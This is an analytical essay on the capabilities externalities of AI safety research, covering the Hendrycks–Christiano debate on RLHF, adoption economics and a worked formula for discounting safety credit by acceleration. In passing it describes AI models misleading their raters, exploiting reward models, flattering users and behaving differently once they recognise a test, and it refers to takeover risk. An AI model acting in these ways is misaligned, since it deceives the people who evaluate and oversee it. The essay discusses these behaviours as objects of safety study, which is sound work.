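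Capabilities research also has plenty of people. In the 2023 exchange, Hendrycks imagined that work on adversarial robustness had turned out to be the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet. He wrote that capabilities researchers would flood into the area, and that safety researchers should then move to something else. On this view, whether a topic counts as safety research can change with the experimental results.

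Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika accepted that advancing capabilities could be worthwhile for a differential improvement in safety, particularly if safety research ever became impossible otherwise. But they saw no need to spend years on general capabilities before studying a safety problem.

A LessWrong commenter similarly suggested working on problems that appear only in more powerful systems. Companies are less likely to do this themselves because these problems are harder and solving them makes less money in the near term. Another commenter asked how anyone could do this, since nobody knows exactly what those problems are and studying them may require systems that don't exist yet. The avoidance position works best for problems that researchers can already reproduce in existing models, such as hidden triggers and hostile inputs.

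### Human values or better summaries?

Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika use preference learning as their main example of a safety goal with a capabilities externality. Someone comparing two summaries is mostly judging which is the better summary, so a model trained on those choices mostly learns to summarise. Hendrycks and his colleagues call such choices task preferences rather than human values, and add that people favour smarter models, especially when rating usefulness.

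Their second objection would apply even if preference learning did not make models more capable. People's preferences can be inconsistent, badly thought out and tied to a particular situation, so they may be a poor guide in the unfamiliar world that highly capable AI would create.

Their alternative is machine ethics, which means training models on considerations that matter in many moral theories, such as wellbeing, promises, special obligations and whether someone intended harm. These considerations contain much less information about how to do general tasks than a large collection of human comparisons does. One possible design is a "moral parliament", which judges a proposed action using several moral theories and can ask people for help when it is unsure. Even machine ethics could have an externality. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results, so making a model better at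 predicting the world in general could improve its consequentialist ethics. They advise researchers against doing this.

The criticism of preference learning is fair for most of the training behind InstructGPT, which rewarded helpfulness to the user. It is weaker as a criticism of preference learning in general, because Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons recorded something much closer to a moral judgment.

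In machine ethics, *Safetywashing* found a capabilities correlation of 0.82 for the ETHICS benchmark of moral knowledge, so larger models seem to learn much of what people consider right and wrong without special effort. Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated the argument that intelligent systems will simply understand ethics, and replied that a model's understanding might fail in unfamiliar situations or when another powerful system tries to exploit its errors. That is a good reason to work on making moral judgment reliable, but not to work on moral knowledge alone.

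### Why build the basic solution first?

Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until someone has implemented the simple solutions. Suppose a researcher in 2016 wanted colleagues to study how an AI system might mislead the people rating its behaviour. The colleagues could answer that nobody trains AI systems on human ratings, that nobody has seen the problem, and that existing systems misbehave in many simpler ways. Once RLHF works, the researcher can train a system that misleads its raters and show it to the colleagues.

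Researchers can also test their theories by building a working system. Christiano thought the safety community took some weak arguments too seriously, and that people could learn more about how RLHF fails by building and studying it. He wrote that much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if learning from people needed an impractical amount of feedback. Finding out that it didn't therefore helped researchers decide what to work on next. More ambitious proposals also need many of the same parts. Debate, for example, still requires researchers to train AI systems on a human judge's expensive decisions.

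Christiano also valued practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thought people who had built such systems would know better, because they had seen small steps and experiments resolve most implementation difficulties. He feared that the alignment community would otherwise avoid any problem whose solution would make AI useful, and perhaps avoid engineering altogether, which would leave it badly prepared to put its own ideas into a real system.

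Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika support part of this argument but draw a different conclusion. They think safety methods need to hold up over time as well as under expert scrutiny, citing a nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem that passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the flaw. Developers have had years to find flaws in RLHF and have found several, including that models exploit their reward models and tell users what they want to hear.

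One objection to Christiano is that RLHF covers up problems. If training removes the visible signs of bad behaviour, developers may feel safe and stop looking for the cause. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak raters and have better ones check the results. He also doubted that obvious failures would push developers to find deep solutions, since they would probably adopt RLHF later or use a cruder fix.

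He found another objection more serious in principle. If training on human judgments can never align very capable systems, then RLHF was not a first step towards aligning them, and most of its benefits aren't real. He called this argument potentially powerful but didn't accept its premise, because most of the arguments he had heard for it applied only to systems beyond human level, and it was unclear how far beyond. He still considered debate, which builds directly on RLHF, a plausible way to align mildly superhuman systems.

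Christiano wrote that improving or studying RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that each project needs an argument that it would help with an important failure. He favoured work such as preventing failures too rare or too dangerous to learn from after release, and getting correct answers in areas where people can't easily judge them. He was also interested in cases where a model seems to have information it doesn't give its users, and in producing small, safe examples of failures that could eventually be catastrophic. A project that makes a chatbot's recipes more appealing would not qualify, even if it used the same algorithm as those projects.

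### Ten units of safety and one of capability

Christiano and Hendrycks agreed on much of the goal. Hendrycks wrote that the underlying aim is to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. Christiano objected to the ratio with a simple comparison. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability for about the same effort. The first has the better ratio, but Christiano would choose the second. He suggested a different formula:

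net value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The first project is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is less than 9. Someone who thinks acceleration is extremely dangerous can still prefer the first project, but they have to argue that X is greater than 9 rather than just cite the ratio of safety progress to acceleration.

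Hendrycks argued that people should not use such a formula to choose their own projects, even if it describes the goal correctly. He drew on the distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness, which determines which actions are best, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they act. For example, the goal on the road is safe driving, but a country would have more accidents if it let drivers estimate the safe speed themselves instead of setting a limit. AI researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, have strong incentives to build better models, and work for competing employers. Hendrycks expected them to overestimate the safety benefit of whatever they wanted to do. A rule against measurable capability gains is easier to apply, particularly in a field with many researchers, though he accepted that people would not always follow it.

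Christiano said this applied deontology, or rule-based ethics, to a case where most of the good arguments for rules don't hold. He thought the question should be treated quantitatively, and he had not seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on capabilities externalities. As he saw it, researchers would be giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

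Hendrycks is right that researchers are poor judges of their own work, and the companies' habit of advertising capability gains as safety gains supports him. A rule against methods that make models more capable leads to the right choice when another method addresses the same problem without doing so. But when the only promising method makes models more capable, the rule leaves the problem unsolved. An outside reviewer could reduce the bias Hendrycks worries about while still allowing research on such methods.

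Christiano and Hendrycks also used the word "capabilities" differently. Christiano pointed out that unreliable AI is a major obstacle to many products, and that companies such as Google hesitate to release systems that confidently state falsehoods. Practical progress on robustness or honesty would therefore be worth a lot of money, and he thought it was misleading to say such research has no externality. Hendrycks replied that commercial value is not the same as general capability. A more honest model may sell better without being any better at reasoning or planning. By the definition used here, Hendrycks is right about what a capabilities externality is, but Christiano identified a separate way for safety research to speed up AI.

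Christiano was more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't train bigger models just to study safety problems sooner. That work increases capabilities more, because doing so is its immediate purpose. Researchers can also wait for others to build the bigger models and do the easy experiments then, whereas a permanent rule against research that makes models more useful would mean that nobody in the safety community ever did those experiments. OpenAI has been more permissive, writing that safety and capabilities often have to advance together and that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

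Christiano suggested that critics should object to publicity instead. He wrote that Anthropic had trained a conversational model very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, and had used it for research without creating much excitement, even though the company believed demonstrations would help it raise money. A company can therefore do useful safety research and choose not to start a race with it. But other companies may choose differently once the research is public, so Christiano's argument answers only part of Hendrycks's concern.

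### Methods that nobody adopts

A safety method reduces risk only if developers use it. If a method costs money and brings in none, they may never put it in a product, because most of the harm from leaving it out falls on other people, as with pollution from factories.

Suppose a method costs a company $20 million a year and reduces the chance of an accident by one in 10,000. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, but the company is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that. The yearly benefits are:

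for society: 0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

for the company: 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million

Society would gain five times what the method costs, but the company would lose $10 million a year by using it. If the method also made the product reliable enough to bring in another $15 million, the company's benefit would rise to $25 million, and it would adopt the method even if it didn't care about the other victims.

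One LessWrong commenter wanted alignment researchers to look for "win-win" advances that improve both alignment and capabilities, since companies are much more likely to deploy them. The commenter thought it was a mistake for safety researchers to worry too much about whether they personally contribute to capabilities.

Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika accept much of the reasoning about adoption. They don't want safety methods to make models less capable, because developers might then refuse to use them, and they encourage research that makes safety features cheaper, more reliable and easier to install. They think the ideal method leaves general capabilities unchanged and costs almost nothing. It could still have commercial value, as a good anomaly detector might.

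The adoption argument also gives less support to research on more profitable methods, because companies are more likely to have developed those without help from safety researchers. In the example, the company would certainly adopt a method that brought in $200 million a year, but a product team would probably be working on it already. Safety researchers can make the most difference with methods that are slightly too expensive or unreliable for companies to use now. If they reduce a method's cost from $20 million to $8 million, the company will adopt it for its $10 million benefit, even if the method adds nothing to the product.

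Laws, liability and insurance can also affect whether companies adopt a safety method. If a government required the $20 million method, companies would have to use it even if it didn't make them money. So whether safety research needs to make models more useful depends partly on how much regulation someone expects. If rules were strict and well enforced, researchers could develop methods that companies dislike and still expect them to be used.

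### Can safety research make a catastrophe more likely?

Adoption can also be a reason not to do safety research. A cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby is not a product, and nobody will release an AI system that they expect to kill them. If safety research removes enough of the danger, a company may release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, while the remaining risk is still far too high. An Effective Altruism Forum post set out this argument, and the arithmetic is simple:

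risk of catastrophe = chance of release × chance of catastrophe if released

Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Without further safety research the chance is 30%, so the company doesn't release the system and the risk is zero for now. Research reduces the chance to 8%. The company then releases it, and the risk rises from zero to 8%.

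If the company's limit had been 40%, it would have released the system even without the research, which would then have reduced the risk from 30% to 8%. If its limit had been 0.1%, the research would have made no immediate difference. The harm therefore comes from companies that would delay a very risky system but still release it before it is safe. Such companies are plausible because a company considering a release has little reason to count the full loss to everyone else, including future generations.

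The argument is stronger if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly. Research on everyday failures could then make each generation of models profitable and apparently safe, until one recognised that it was in a test and behaved differently outside it. If danger instead grows gradually, smaller failures give better warning, and every improvement reduces the harm. The post's writer thought that theoretical research had a larger counterfactual effect on safety, because companies have less reason to pay for it. But even this research could do harm if it supplied the last step needed to make a nearly general system profitable.

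The writer still favoured continuing safety research, partly because a research programme is easier to stop than to start. A commenter thought the opposite is often true, because a line of research can be very hard to end once people earn a living from it, particularly if only they are qualified to judge it.

Others have gone further. Nielsen, who thinks practical alignment work speeds up AI, criticised the assumption that moving a researcher from capabilities to alignment is clearly an improvement. In a LessWrong post, one writer argued that safety research should stop, or continue only in secure private settings. The writer thought AI systems were still failing in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing these failures would leave only ones that people could neither foresee nor understand. The writer also argued that companies were getting valuable safety research for free, and that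 stopping it would slow them down and let the public see the failures while they were still small.

A commenter on that post estimated that more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities and was just as good at it, the capabilities workforce would grow by less than 10%. Their accidental contribution while working on safety should be smaller still, whereas stopping would remove nearly all the work on safety. The comparison is a good starting point, but it assumes that a researcher's influence depends on effort. Habryka claimed that, in the case of ChatGPT, a small group had removed the obstacle holding back a whole industry, which a headcount can't rule out.

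Another commenter compared safety research with rocketry, arguing that engineers learned to control simple machines long before they tried to land rockets on barges, and would have been foolish to skip those machines because they were not rockets. A critic answered that alignment research has to bring a working solution closer by more than it brings dangerous AI closer. The critic added that few safety researchers could explain how interpreting and adjusting today's language models would lead to a safe system more capable than people.

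Hendrycks, Woodside and Mazeika acknowledged in 2022 that safety is commercially valuable, so even research with no effect on general capabilities could bring dangerous AI closer. They considered this effect very small compared with that of capabilities research. They also thought that objecting to any acceleration "proves too much", because it would rule out things that nearly everyone in the debate wants. For example, public warnings about extinction draw attention to AI, which can attract investors, so a person who objected to all acceleration would have to keep quiet about the danger.

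This defeats the absolute rule, but it doesn't show that any particular project is worthwhile. Someone can accept the small acceleration from a public warning and still object to the larger one from a better chatbot. The commercial effect can also be large. In the exchange with Christiano, Hendrycks wrote that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had helped ChatGPT arrive far earlier and had sent billions of dollars into AI. InstructGPT did have a large capabilities externality by his definition, but the money came because people wanted the product, and a method that made models no smarter could have the same result.

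### Intention, method and effect

None of these positions settles what "safety research" should mean. *Safetywashing* argues that researchers define the field poorly and measure it inconsistently, which leaves people unsure how to contribute. *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025) defends a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That includes work to stop a hiring system from discriminating as well as work to prevent an AI takeover.

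Research can be classified either by its method or by its effect. Suppose a team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably. The team collects examples in which the model ignored a word limit, missed a step or kept working after a user told it to stop, then uses human feedback to reduce these failures.

| Test | What decides the matter | Does the training count as safety research? |
|---|---|---|
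| Intention | What the project is for | Yes, if its aim is to reduce harm |
| Method | Which techniques or topics it uses | Yes if the list includes RLHF, no if it excludes instruction following |
| Effect | What changes because of it | Only if it reduces harm |

If intention determines what counts as safety research, the same training can be safety research for one team and product development for another. One team may want an AI agent to stop when a person tells it to, and another may want fewer customer complaints, but they could use identical data and produce identical models. Dan H raised a real case. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had collected difficult text examples designed to fool models before Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began a similar project. He asked whether, if Redwood's project was alignment research, researchers at Meta who had no interest in existential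 risk were also doing alignment research.

A defender of the 2025 definition could accept that whether a project counts as safety research depends on its purpose. People often classify work this way. An unsuccessful cancer trial, for example, is still cancer research. But a project's purpose is easy to misdescribe, and companies and grant applicants have reasons to describe it as safety. Knowing that a project aims to reduce harm is also not enough to judge whether it succeeds or what else it does.

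Classifying research by method avoids questions about motives, but the result depends on who decides which methods count as safety research. Many researchers regard RLHF as an alignment technique, so using it to train models to follow instructions would count. Hendrycks and Mazeika list executing clear instructions as a general capability, so under their classification it would not. Christiano rejects this kind of test when he says that RLHF research is not automatically alignment research. People can also start using methods and tests for other purposes, as they did with GPQA.

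Research should ultimately be judged by its effect on safety, but that effect is hard to predict and can depend on who uses the model. Better instruction following makes an agent more likely to stop when its owner tells it to, but also more likely to help a criminal. InstructGPT's toxicity also depended on what users told it to do.

The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Say the training raises the share of ordinary instructions the model follows from 80% to 95%, and the share of "stop" commands it obeys from 80% to 90%. The model has become better at stopping, but if models that follow 95% of ordinary instructions usually obey 93% of stop commands, it is 3 points below the trend. With ordinary instruction following as the measure of capability, the team's differential safety progress is therefore −3 points. If the team had concentrated on stop commands and reached 99%,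 its differential progress would have been +6 points.

The team can improve its chances by choosing a more specific target. In *Safetywashing*, keeping to a rule when a user argued against it correlated much less with capability than following simple instructions did. Training models to keep to rules under that pressure would more directly address the fear that someone could talk an AI system out of its restrictions, and larger models are less likely to acquire this skill by default.

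One Effective Altruism Forum commenter would judge research by its separate effects on many risks and benefits rather than divide it into safety and capabilities. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which reduces the chance that they will pursue the wrong goals. It also makes those systems more commercially viable, which could hasten misuse or an arms race. The commenter suggested that perhaps people should give the high-status label "safety research" to work whose overall balance of effects is better than that of most other research.

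That would make the label "safety research" depend on a calculation that nobody can complete when a project begins. Intention is a more practical test of who belongs to the field, because a funder can ask what a project is for and whether its plan fits that aim. But membership shouldn't decide how much credit the work gets. A medical trial that harms its patients is still medical research, and a sincere safety project can still deserve no safety credit. The instruction-following team could pass the intention test on its first day, while a funder waited to see how the training affected the model's response to stop commands, its performance on ordinary tasks and the company's release date.

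## How large should the discount be?

A funder who knew how a project had affected stop commands, ordinary tasks and a company's release date would still need a way to combine the results. Researchers and funders have written several rules for handling these externalities, but most concern what to measure, report or exclude, and none produces a percentage discount. To set one, someone has to judge how much the risk to the world increases when dangerous AI arrives a day sooner.

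### Fifteen questions for researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on safety, for example by checking ImageNet accuracy or the reward an agent earns in Atari games. Their questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, can also reveal effects that benchmarks miss. Eight of its questions cover how the work would reduce existential risk, and six cover capabilities. One of the capability questions is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how good people are at the skill being studied. Answering it requires no experiment, but a skill could correlate with intelligence in people but not in language models.

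The examples in "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" show how hard its risk sheet is to turn into a discount. The sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training notes that the method makes image models less accurate and more expensive to train. Under the question about hastening general capabilities, it says that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" still leaves the boxes for capability gains unticked, on the grounds that this improvement was a one-off and wasn't part of the paper.

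That describes the paper fairly but is a poor estimate of its externality. The induction heads research would have passed for the same reason, since other people used it to design H3.

The accuracy lost in adversarial training is evidence of a small externality, but it also led Hendrycks and Mazeika to tick the box for competitive pressure. They treat that tick as a sign that developers may not use a method unless firm regulations require it. They don't assign points to any answer, and they warn that no single answer decides whether work reduces existential risk.

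Researchers can report unflattering answers on the sheet, as *The Expertise Problem* did, and a funder can learn from them. But researchers fill in the sheet about their own work, and Hendrycks himself expects them to overrate the safety benefits of projects they want to do.

### Reporting correlations

*Safetywashing* recommends that creators of new safety benchmarks report the benchmarks' capabilities correlations, and that model developers claim improved safety only if they have made differential progress.

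There are signs that *Safetywashing* has influenced later work. MASK, PropensityBench and XL-SafetyBench each included some comparison of safety scores with a measure of capability, although MASK shares several researchers with *Safetywashing* and the other two may have included the comparison for other reasons. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is a clearer case. It used the data and code from *Safetywashing* to choose nine benchmarks for its evaluation, which it called "safetywashing-proof". The nine covered ethics, jailbreaks, bias and calibration. It averaged the scores on the three jailbreak tests into one because they rose and fell together.

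The label is too generous. The nine include the sycophancy test, whose scores are far from independent of capability (the correlation was −0.67). They also include MACHIAVELLI and BBQ, for which the two versions of *Safetywashing* report some correlations with opposite signs. The researchers cared about whether a company could pass off a larger model as safety progress, and a company would struggle to do that with sycophancy. But the low or negative correlations don't show that work on these nine problems has no effect on capability.

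### What funders ask for

The US National Science Foundation included a related test in its 2023 funding call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a partnership with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded proposals whose safety gains would come mainly as a "downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The planned budget was $10 million a year for two years, to fund about nine projects each year.

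*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a LessWrong announcement of the call, described research with high capabilities externalities as explicitly out of scope. One reader objected that the call's wording was narrower. On this reading, it excluded work that makes a system safer only by making it less incompetent, but not necessarily work that improves a model's awareness of its situation, or tools that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

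The objection is right. The NSF wording would have excluded a team that trained a more accurate image classifier and reported better anomaly detection, but not a team that discovered something like induction heads, because the call asked for methods of interpreting what models do internally. The clause excludes safety gains that capability would have brought anyway, which is the redundancy problem, but it doesn't test whether the research accelerates capabilities. The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks considers adversarial robustness one of the areas where researchers can most easily avoid externalities.

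NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme, so the clause governed a real funding competition. The total doesn't show how strictly reviewers applied the clause. NSF has since archived the call.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a larger and more recent call, focused on relevance to catastrophe. It offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy said it might ask them to connect their proposals to two scenarios that worried it. In one, AI agents near human level develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people and current safety techniques stop working.

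A project could fit these scenarios very well and still have a large externality. For example, one of the 21 areas was training language models that are weak when they answer immediately but much stronger when they reason at length in ordinary language. Overseers could read more of such a model's reasoning, but the training method might also interest a developer who wanted a better reasoning model. The funder would have to weigh the two effects, and a statement of the threat the project addresses doesn't help with that.

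### A formula for the discount

Three quantities are enough for a simple calculation. Let S be the number of percentage points by which a project reduces the risk of catastrophe, leaving any acceleration aside. Let T be the number of days by which it brings dangerous AI closer, after allowing for what others would have done. And let p be the risk, in percentage points, that each lost day adds. Then:

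net risk reduction = S − pT

discount = pT / S

If the discount is 30%, the project deserves credit for 70% of its safety benefit. If the discount is above 100%, the project does more harm than good. The formula is a version of Christiano's, with p standing for the harm from acceleration, which he called X.

Take a project with invented numbers that reduces risk by 0.02 percentage points and brings dangerous AI three days closer. Suppose an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk by 2 points, so each day is worth 2/365, or about 0.0055 points:

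discount = 0.0055 × 3 / 0.02 = 82%

If a year is worth only 1 point, the discount is 41%. If a year is worth 2 points but the project takes away 28 days, the discount is 767%, and the project adds about 0.13 points of risk. The table shows other combinations for the same safety benefit.

| Value of an extra year | 1 day lost | 3 days lost | 28 days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1% | 4% | 38% |
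| 1 point | 14% | 41% | 384% |
| 2 points | 27% | 82% | 767% |
| 5 points | 68% | 205% | 1,918% |

An analyst can estimate S and T from smaller judgments. Suppose one kind of failure accounts for 5 points of risk, the project solves 2% of the problem, and there is a 20% chance that developers will use the solution when it matters. Then S is 5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.02 points. For T, suppose the project makes AI progress 2% faster for 150 days, after which someone else would have found the same method. Then T is 0.02 × 150 = 3 days. T should also include any acceleration from new customers and investors, which a before-and-after test of one model can't detect.

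The three inputs are too uncertain for the 82% to be taken literally. If each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, because the logarithms of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. That gives a range from 12%, a minor deduction, to about 550%, which would mean the research does serious harm.

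It is often easier to work out how much acceleration would cancel the benefit:

break-even T = S / p

The invented project breaks even if it brings dangerous AI closer by 3.65 days when a year is worth 2 points, or by 7.3 days when a year is worth 1. A funder may not know whether a paper will bring dangerous AI closer by two hours or half a day, but may still be confident that it won't be more than three days. That is enough to know that the project does more good than harm at either value.

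The same calculation gives the risk reduction a project needs to offset a given acceleration. If RLHF brought powerful AI four to eight weeks closer, as Habryka's estimates imply, and a year is worth 2 points, RLHF research had to reduce the risk by about 0.15 to 0.31 points to break even. Christiano attributed a few days of acceleration to his own work, which a reduction of about 0.02 points would offset.

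The discount for a typical project can be very different from the average across a group. Suppose a funder supports ten projects that each reduce risk by 0.02 points before any discount. Nine cause no acceleration, and the tenth speeds up capabilities by 30 days. The typical discount is zero, but the average acceleration is three days, so the discount for the whole group is 82%. Together, the ten projects reduce risk by only 0.036 points. Without the tenth, they would reduce it by 0.18, five times as much. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that a few findings have most of the impact, funders should spend more effort on spotting the rare project with a large externality than on estimating small discounts for the rest.

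Ranking projects by their discounts would also be a mistake, because a project with a high discount can still have the larger net benefit. A project that reduces risk by 0.1 points and has an 80% discount is worth 0.02 points, while one that reduces risk by 0.01 points and has a 5% discount is worth 0.0095. A funder who simply preferred low discounts would choose the second. Christiano saw the same mistake in judging projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities.

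### What is a day worth?

Doubling p changes the discount as much as doubling T, but an error in p does more damage in practice. A funder who overestimates T, the acceleration from a project, may underestimate it for another, so some of these errors will cancel out across many grants. But p, the price of a day, is the same for every grant, so an error in it skews every discount in the same direction.

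People disagree about p partly because they disagree about the total risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% can't believe that one more year of preparation would reduce it by 2 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 50% may find 2 points a year low.

They also disagree about how the world would use the time. An extra year is worth a lot if governments pass good laws and researchers solve important problems, and very little if everyone carries on as before. It could be harmful if only the more careful developers slow down and the others catch up. Earlier AI might also help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics, in which case the protection lost by waiting has to be subtracted from the benefit.

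The discount also depends on when the lost time falls. Christiano thought that bringing the public's discovery of chatbots forward by a week did little harm, partly because people weren't doing much to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018. Early research that moves the whole history of AI forward by three days likewise removes three days from a period when little of this work is happening. Later research that shortens the final stretch by three days does more harm, because many more people are then working on systems that are nearly dangerous. If losing a year does 0.2 points of harm in the early period and 4 points in the late one, the same project has a discount of 8% if it removes early days and 164% if it removes late ones.

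Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slowdown that would provide an extra year or two. If a year is worth 2 points, that slowdown would reduce the risk by 2 to 4 points, as much as 100 to 200 projects like the invented one before any discount. If a year is worth 0.1 points, the slowdown would do only as much as five to ten such projects and would be hard to justify. So people who support this kind of slowdown for safety reasons should usually count lost time as a substantial harm, and they should give it similar weight when their own companies' safety teams do research that also improves the product.

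A day gained or lost because of a paper may be worth less than a day of negotiated slowdown. Developers could agree to use a negotiated slowdown for safety work and outside checks, but nobody plans how to use the three days that a paper happens to add or take away.

Some people would put a much higher value on extra time. One critic of Amodei guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 20% if Anthropic led its rivals by three months, and substantially lower if it led by two or three years and used the time well. If "substantially lower" means 10% with a lead of two years and three months, each of the two extra years would be worth 5 points, and the invented project would do about twice as much harm as good. But this estimate is for time in the lead, which a company can use for safety work without being overtaken. A day's delay for everyone could be worth much less than a day's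 lead.

Part of the disagreement about p disappears if extra time is valuable only because safety researchers can use it. Suppose 1,000 equally productive researchers reduce the risk by 2 points a year between them. A team of ten then reduces it by 0.02 points in a year, and the team breaks even if its work costs 1% of a year, or 3.65 days. If the researchers are only half as effective as that, the value of a year and the value of the team's work both fall by half, and the break-even point stays the same:

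break-even T = 365 × (size of team / size of field)

This is Christiano's argument that it makes no sense to give up alignment research just to gain time for alignment research. But the cancellation fails if the time has other uses. If research accounts for only 1 of the 2 points, and new laws and institutions for the other, the team reduces the risk by 0.01 points while each lost day still adds as much risk as before. The discount for three days then rises from 82% to 164%. Two people who agree about a team's research could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them expects more from governments.

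### Counting people

The same method can adjust a count of safety researchers. Imagine 100 people, of whom 40 do work with a discount of 80%, 30 do work with a discount of 20%, and 30 do work with a discount of 5%. The adjusted count is:

40 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.95 = 8 + 24 + 28.5 = 60.5

All three discounts depend on p, the value of a year, so they change together when p changes. The table assumes that the original discounts used a p of 2 points a year.

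| Value of an extra year | Discounts for the three groups | 100 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0%, 0%, 0% | 100 |
| 1 point | 40%, 10%, 2.5% | 80 |
| 2 points | 80%, 20%, 5% | 60.5 |
| 5 points | 200%, 50%, 12.5% | 1 |

At 5 points a year, the harm done by the group of 40 cancels nearly all the good done by the other 60. Putting people in the wrong group has a modest effect by comparison. If ten of the 40 belong in the group with the 20% discount, the count at 2 points a year rises from 60.5 to 66.5.

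If the 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted at four AI companies were divided like the imaginary 100, they would count as 299 people at 1 point a year, 226 at 2 points and about five at 5 points. The proportions are invented, so these are not estimates of the companies' real safety effort. To make an estimate, an analyst would need to know in some detail what the 373 people work on. "Alignment" would be too broad a category, because it could include both someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and someone who trains it to write better summaries.

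An adjusted count also assumes that everyone's work has the same safety benefit before the discount. If the 40 people in the heavily discounted group each do three times as much for safety as the others, then at 2 points a year the group contributes 24 instead of 8, and the total is 76.5.

An analyst who publishes an adjusted count should also give the unadjusted count, the discount for each group, and the assumed value of a year. Readers who disagree about the value of a year can then recalculate the total. If the analyst publishes only the 60.5, readers can't tell whether a low figure means that a company employs few safety researchers or that the analyst fears acceleration.

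### Deducting twice

An analyst can easily discount a project more than once for the same reason. Suppose a project appears to reduce risk by 0.05 points, but 60% of that reduction would have happened anyway as models became more capable. The analyst rightly sets S at 0.02. If the project accelerates capabilities by three days, and a year of acceleration adds 1 point of risk, the discount is 41%, which leaves about 0.012 points. If the analyst then takes off another 60% because the safety benchmark tracks capability, only 0.005 points remain, which is too low because S already excludes that 60%.

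Benefits and harms should both be measured against what other researchers would have done. If someone else would have found the method 150 days later, the project deserves credit only for the benefit of having it 150 days early, and blame only for the acceleration in that period. Counting only the early arrival as a benefit while blaming the project for everything the method ever does to AI progress greatly exaggerates the discount, and the reverse error makes it far too small. An analyst who has already reduced T because of the overhang argument that later progress will slow down shouldn't also lower p for the same reason.

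The capabilities correlation should not be used as the discount, even though *Safetywashing* and later studies provide dozens of correlations that look like percentages. TruthfulQA's correlation is 0.81, but a team that only corrects a thousand misconceptions and causes almost no acceleration has a discount close to zero, not 81%, even if its work has a small S.

The method gives even stranger results for sycophancy, whose correlation of −0.67 would become a 67% bonus. Under this method, no project could do net harm, because a correlation can't be greater than 1. A correlation also contains no information about days or what a day is worth.

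Correlations also depend heavily on the choice of measure. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight phone-operating AI agents in 684 situations where safety was at stake. Two measures from this test had correlations of 0.91 and 0.24 with the agents' general ability to use a phone. The set of models matters as well. Wang and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.85 fell to 0.16 in a larger sample. If these correlations were used as discounts, a research team could lose or keep most of its credit because of a choice of measure or models that had nothing to do with its work.

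An analyst also cannot safely use one benchmark to represent a whole field. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those for the same safety concept often did not. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, correlations between benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. A single "capabilities correlation for bias research" would therefore depend on which bias benchmark the analyst used.

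A high correlation is a reason to lower S, since part of the safety gain would probably have come with the next model, and to look harder for a capabilities externality. If an application is built around a benchmark with a correlation of 0.81, the funder could ask the team to test one model's general capabilities before and after applying its method, and then estimate T from the result.
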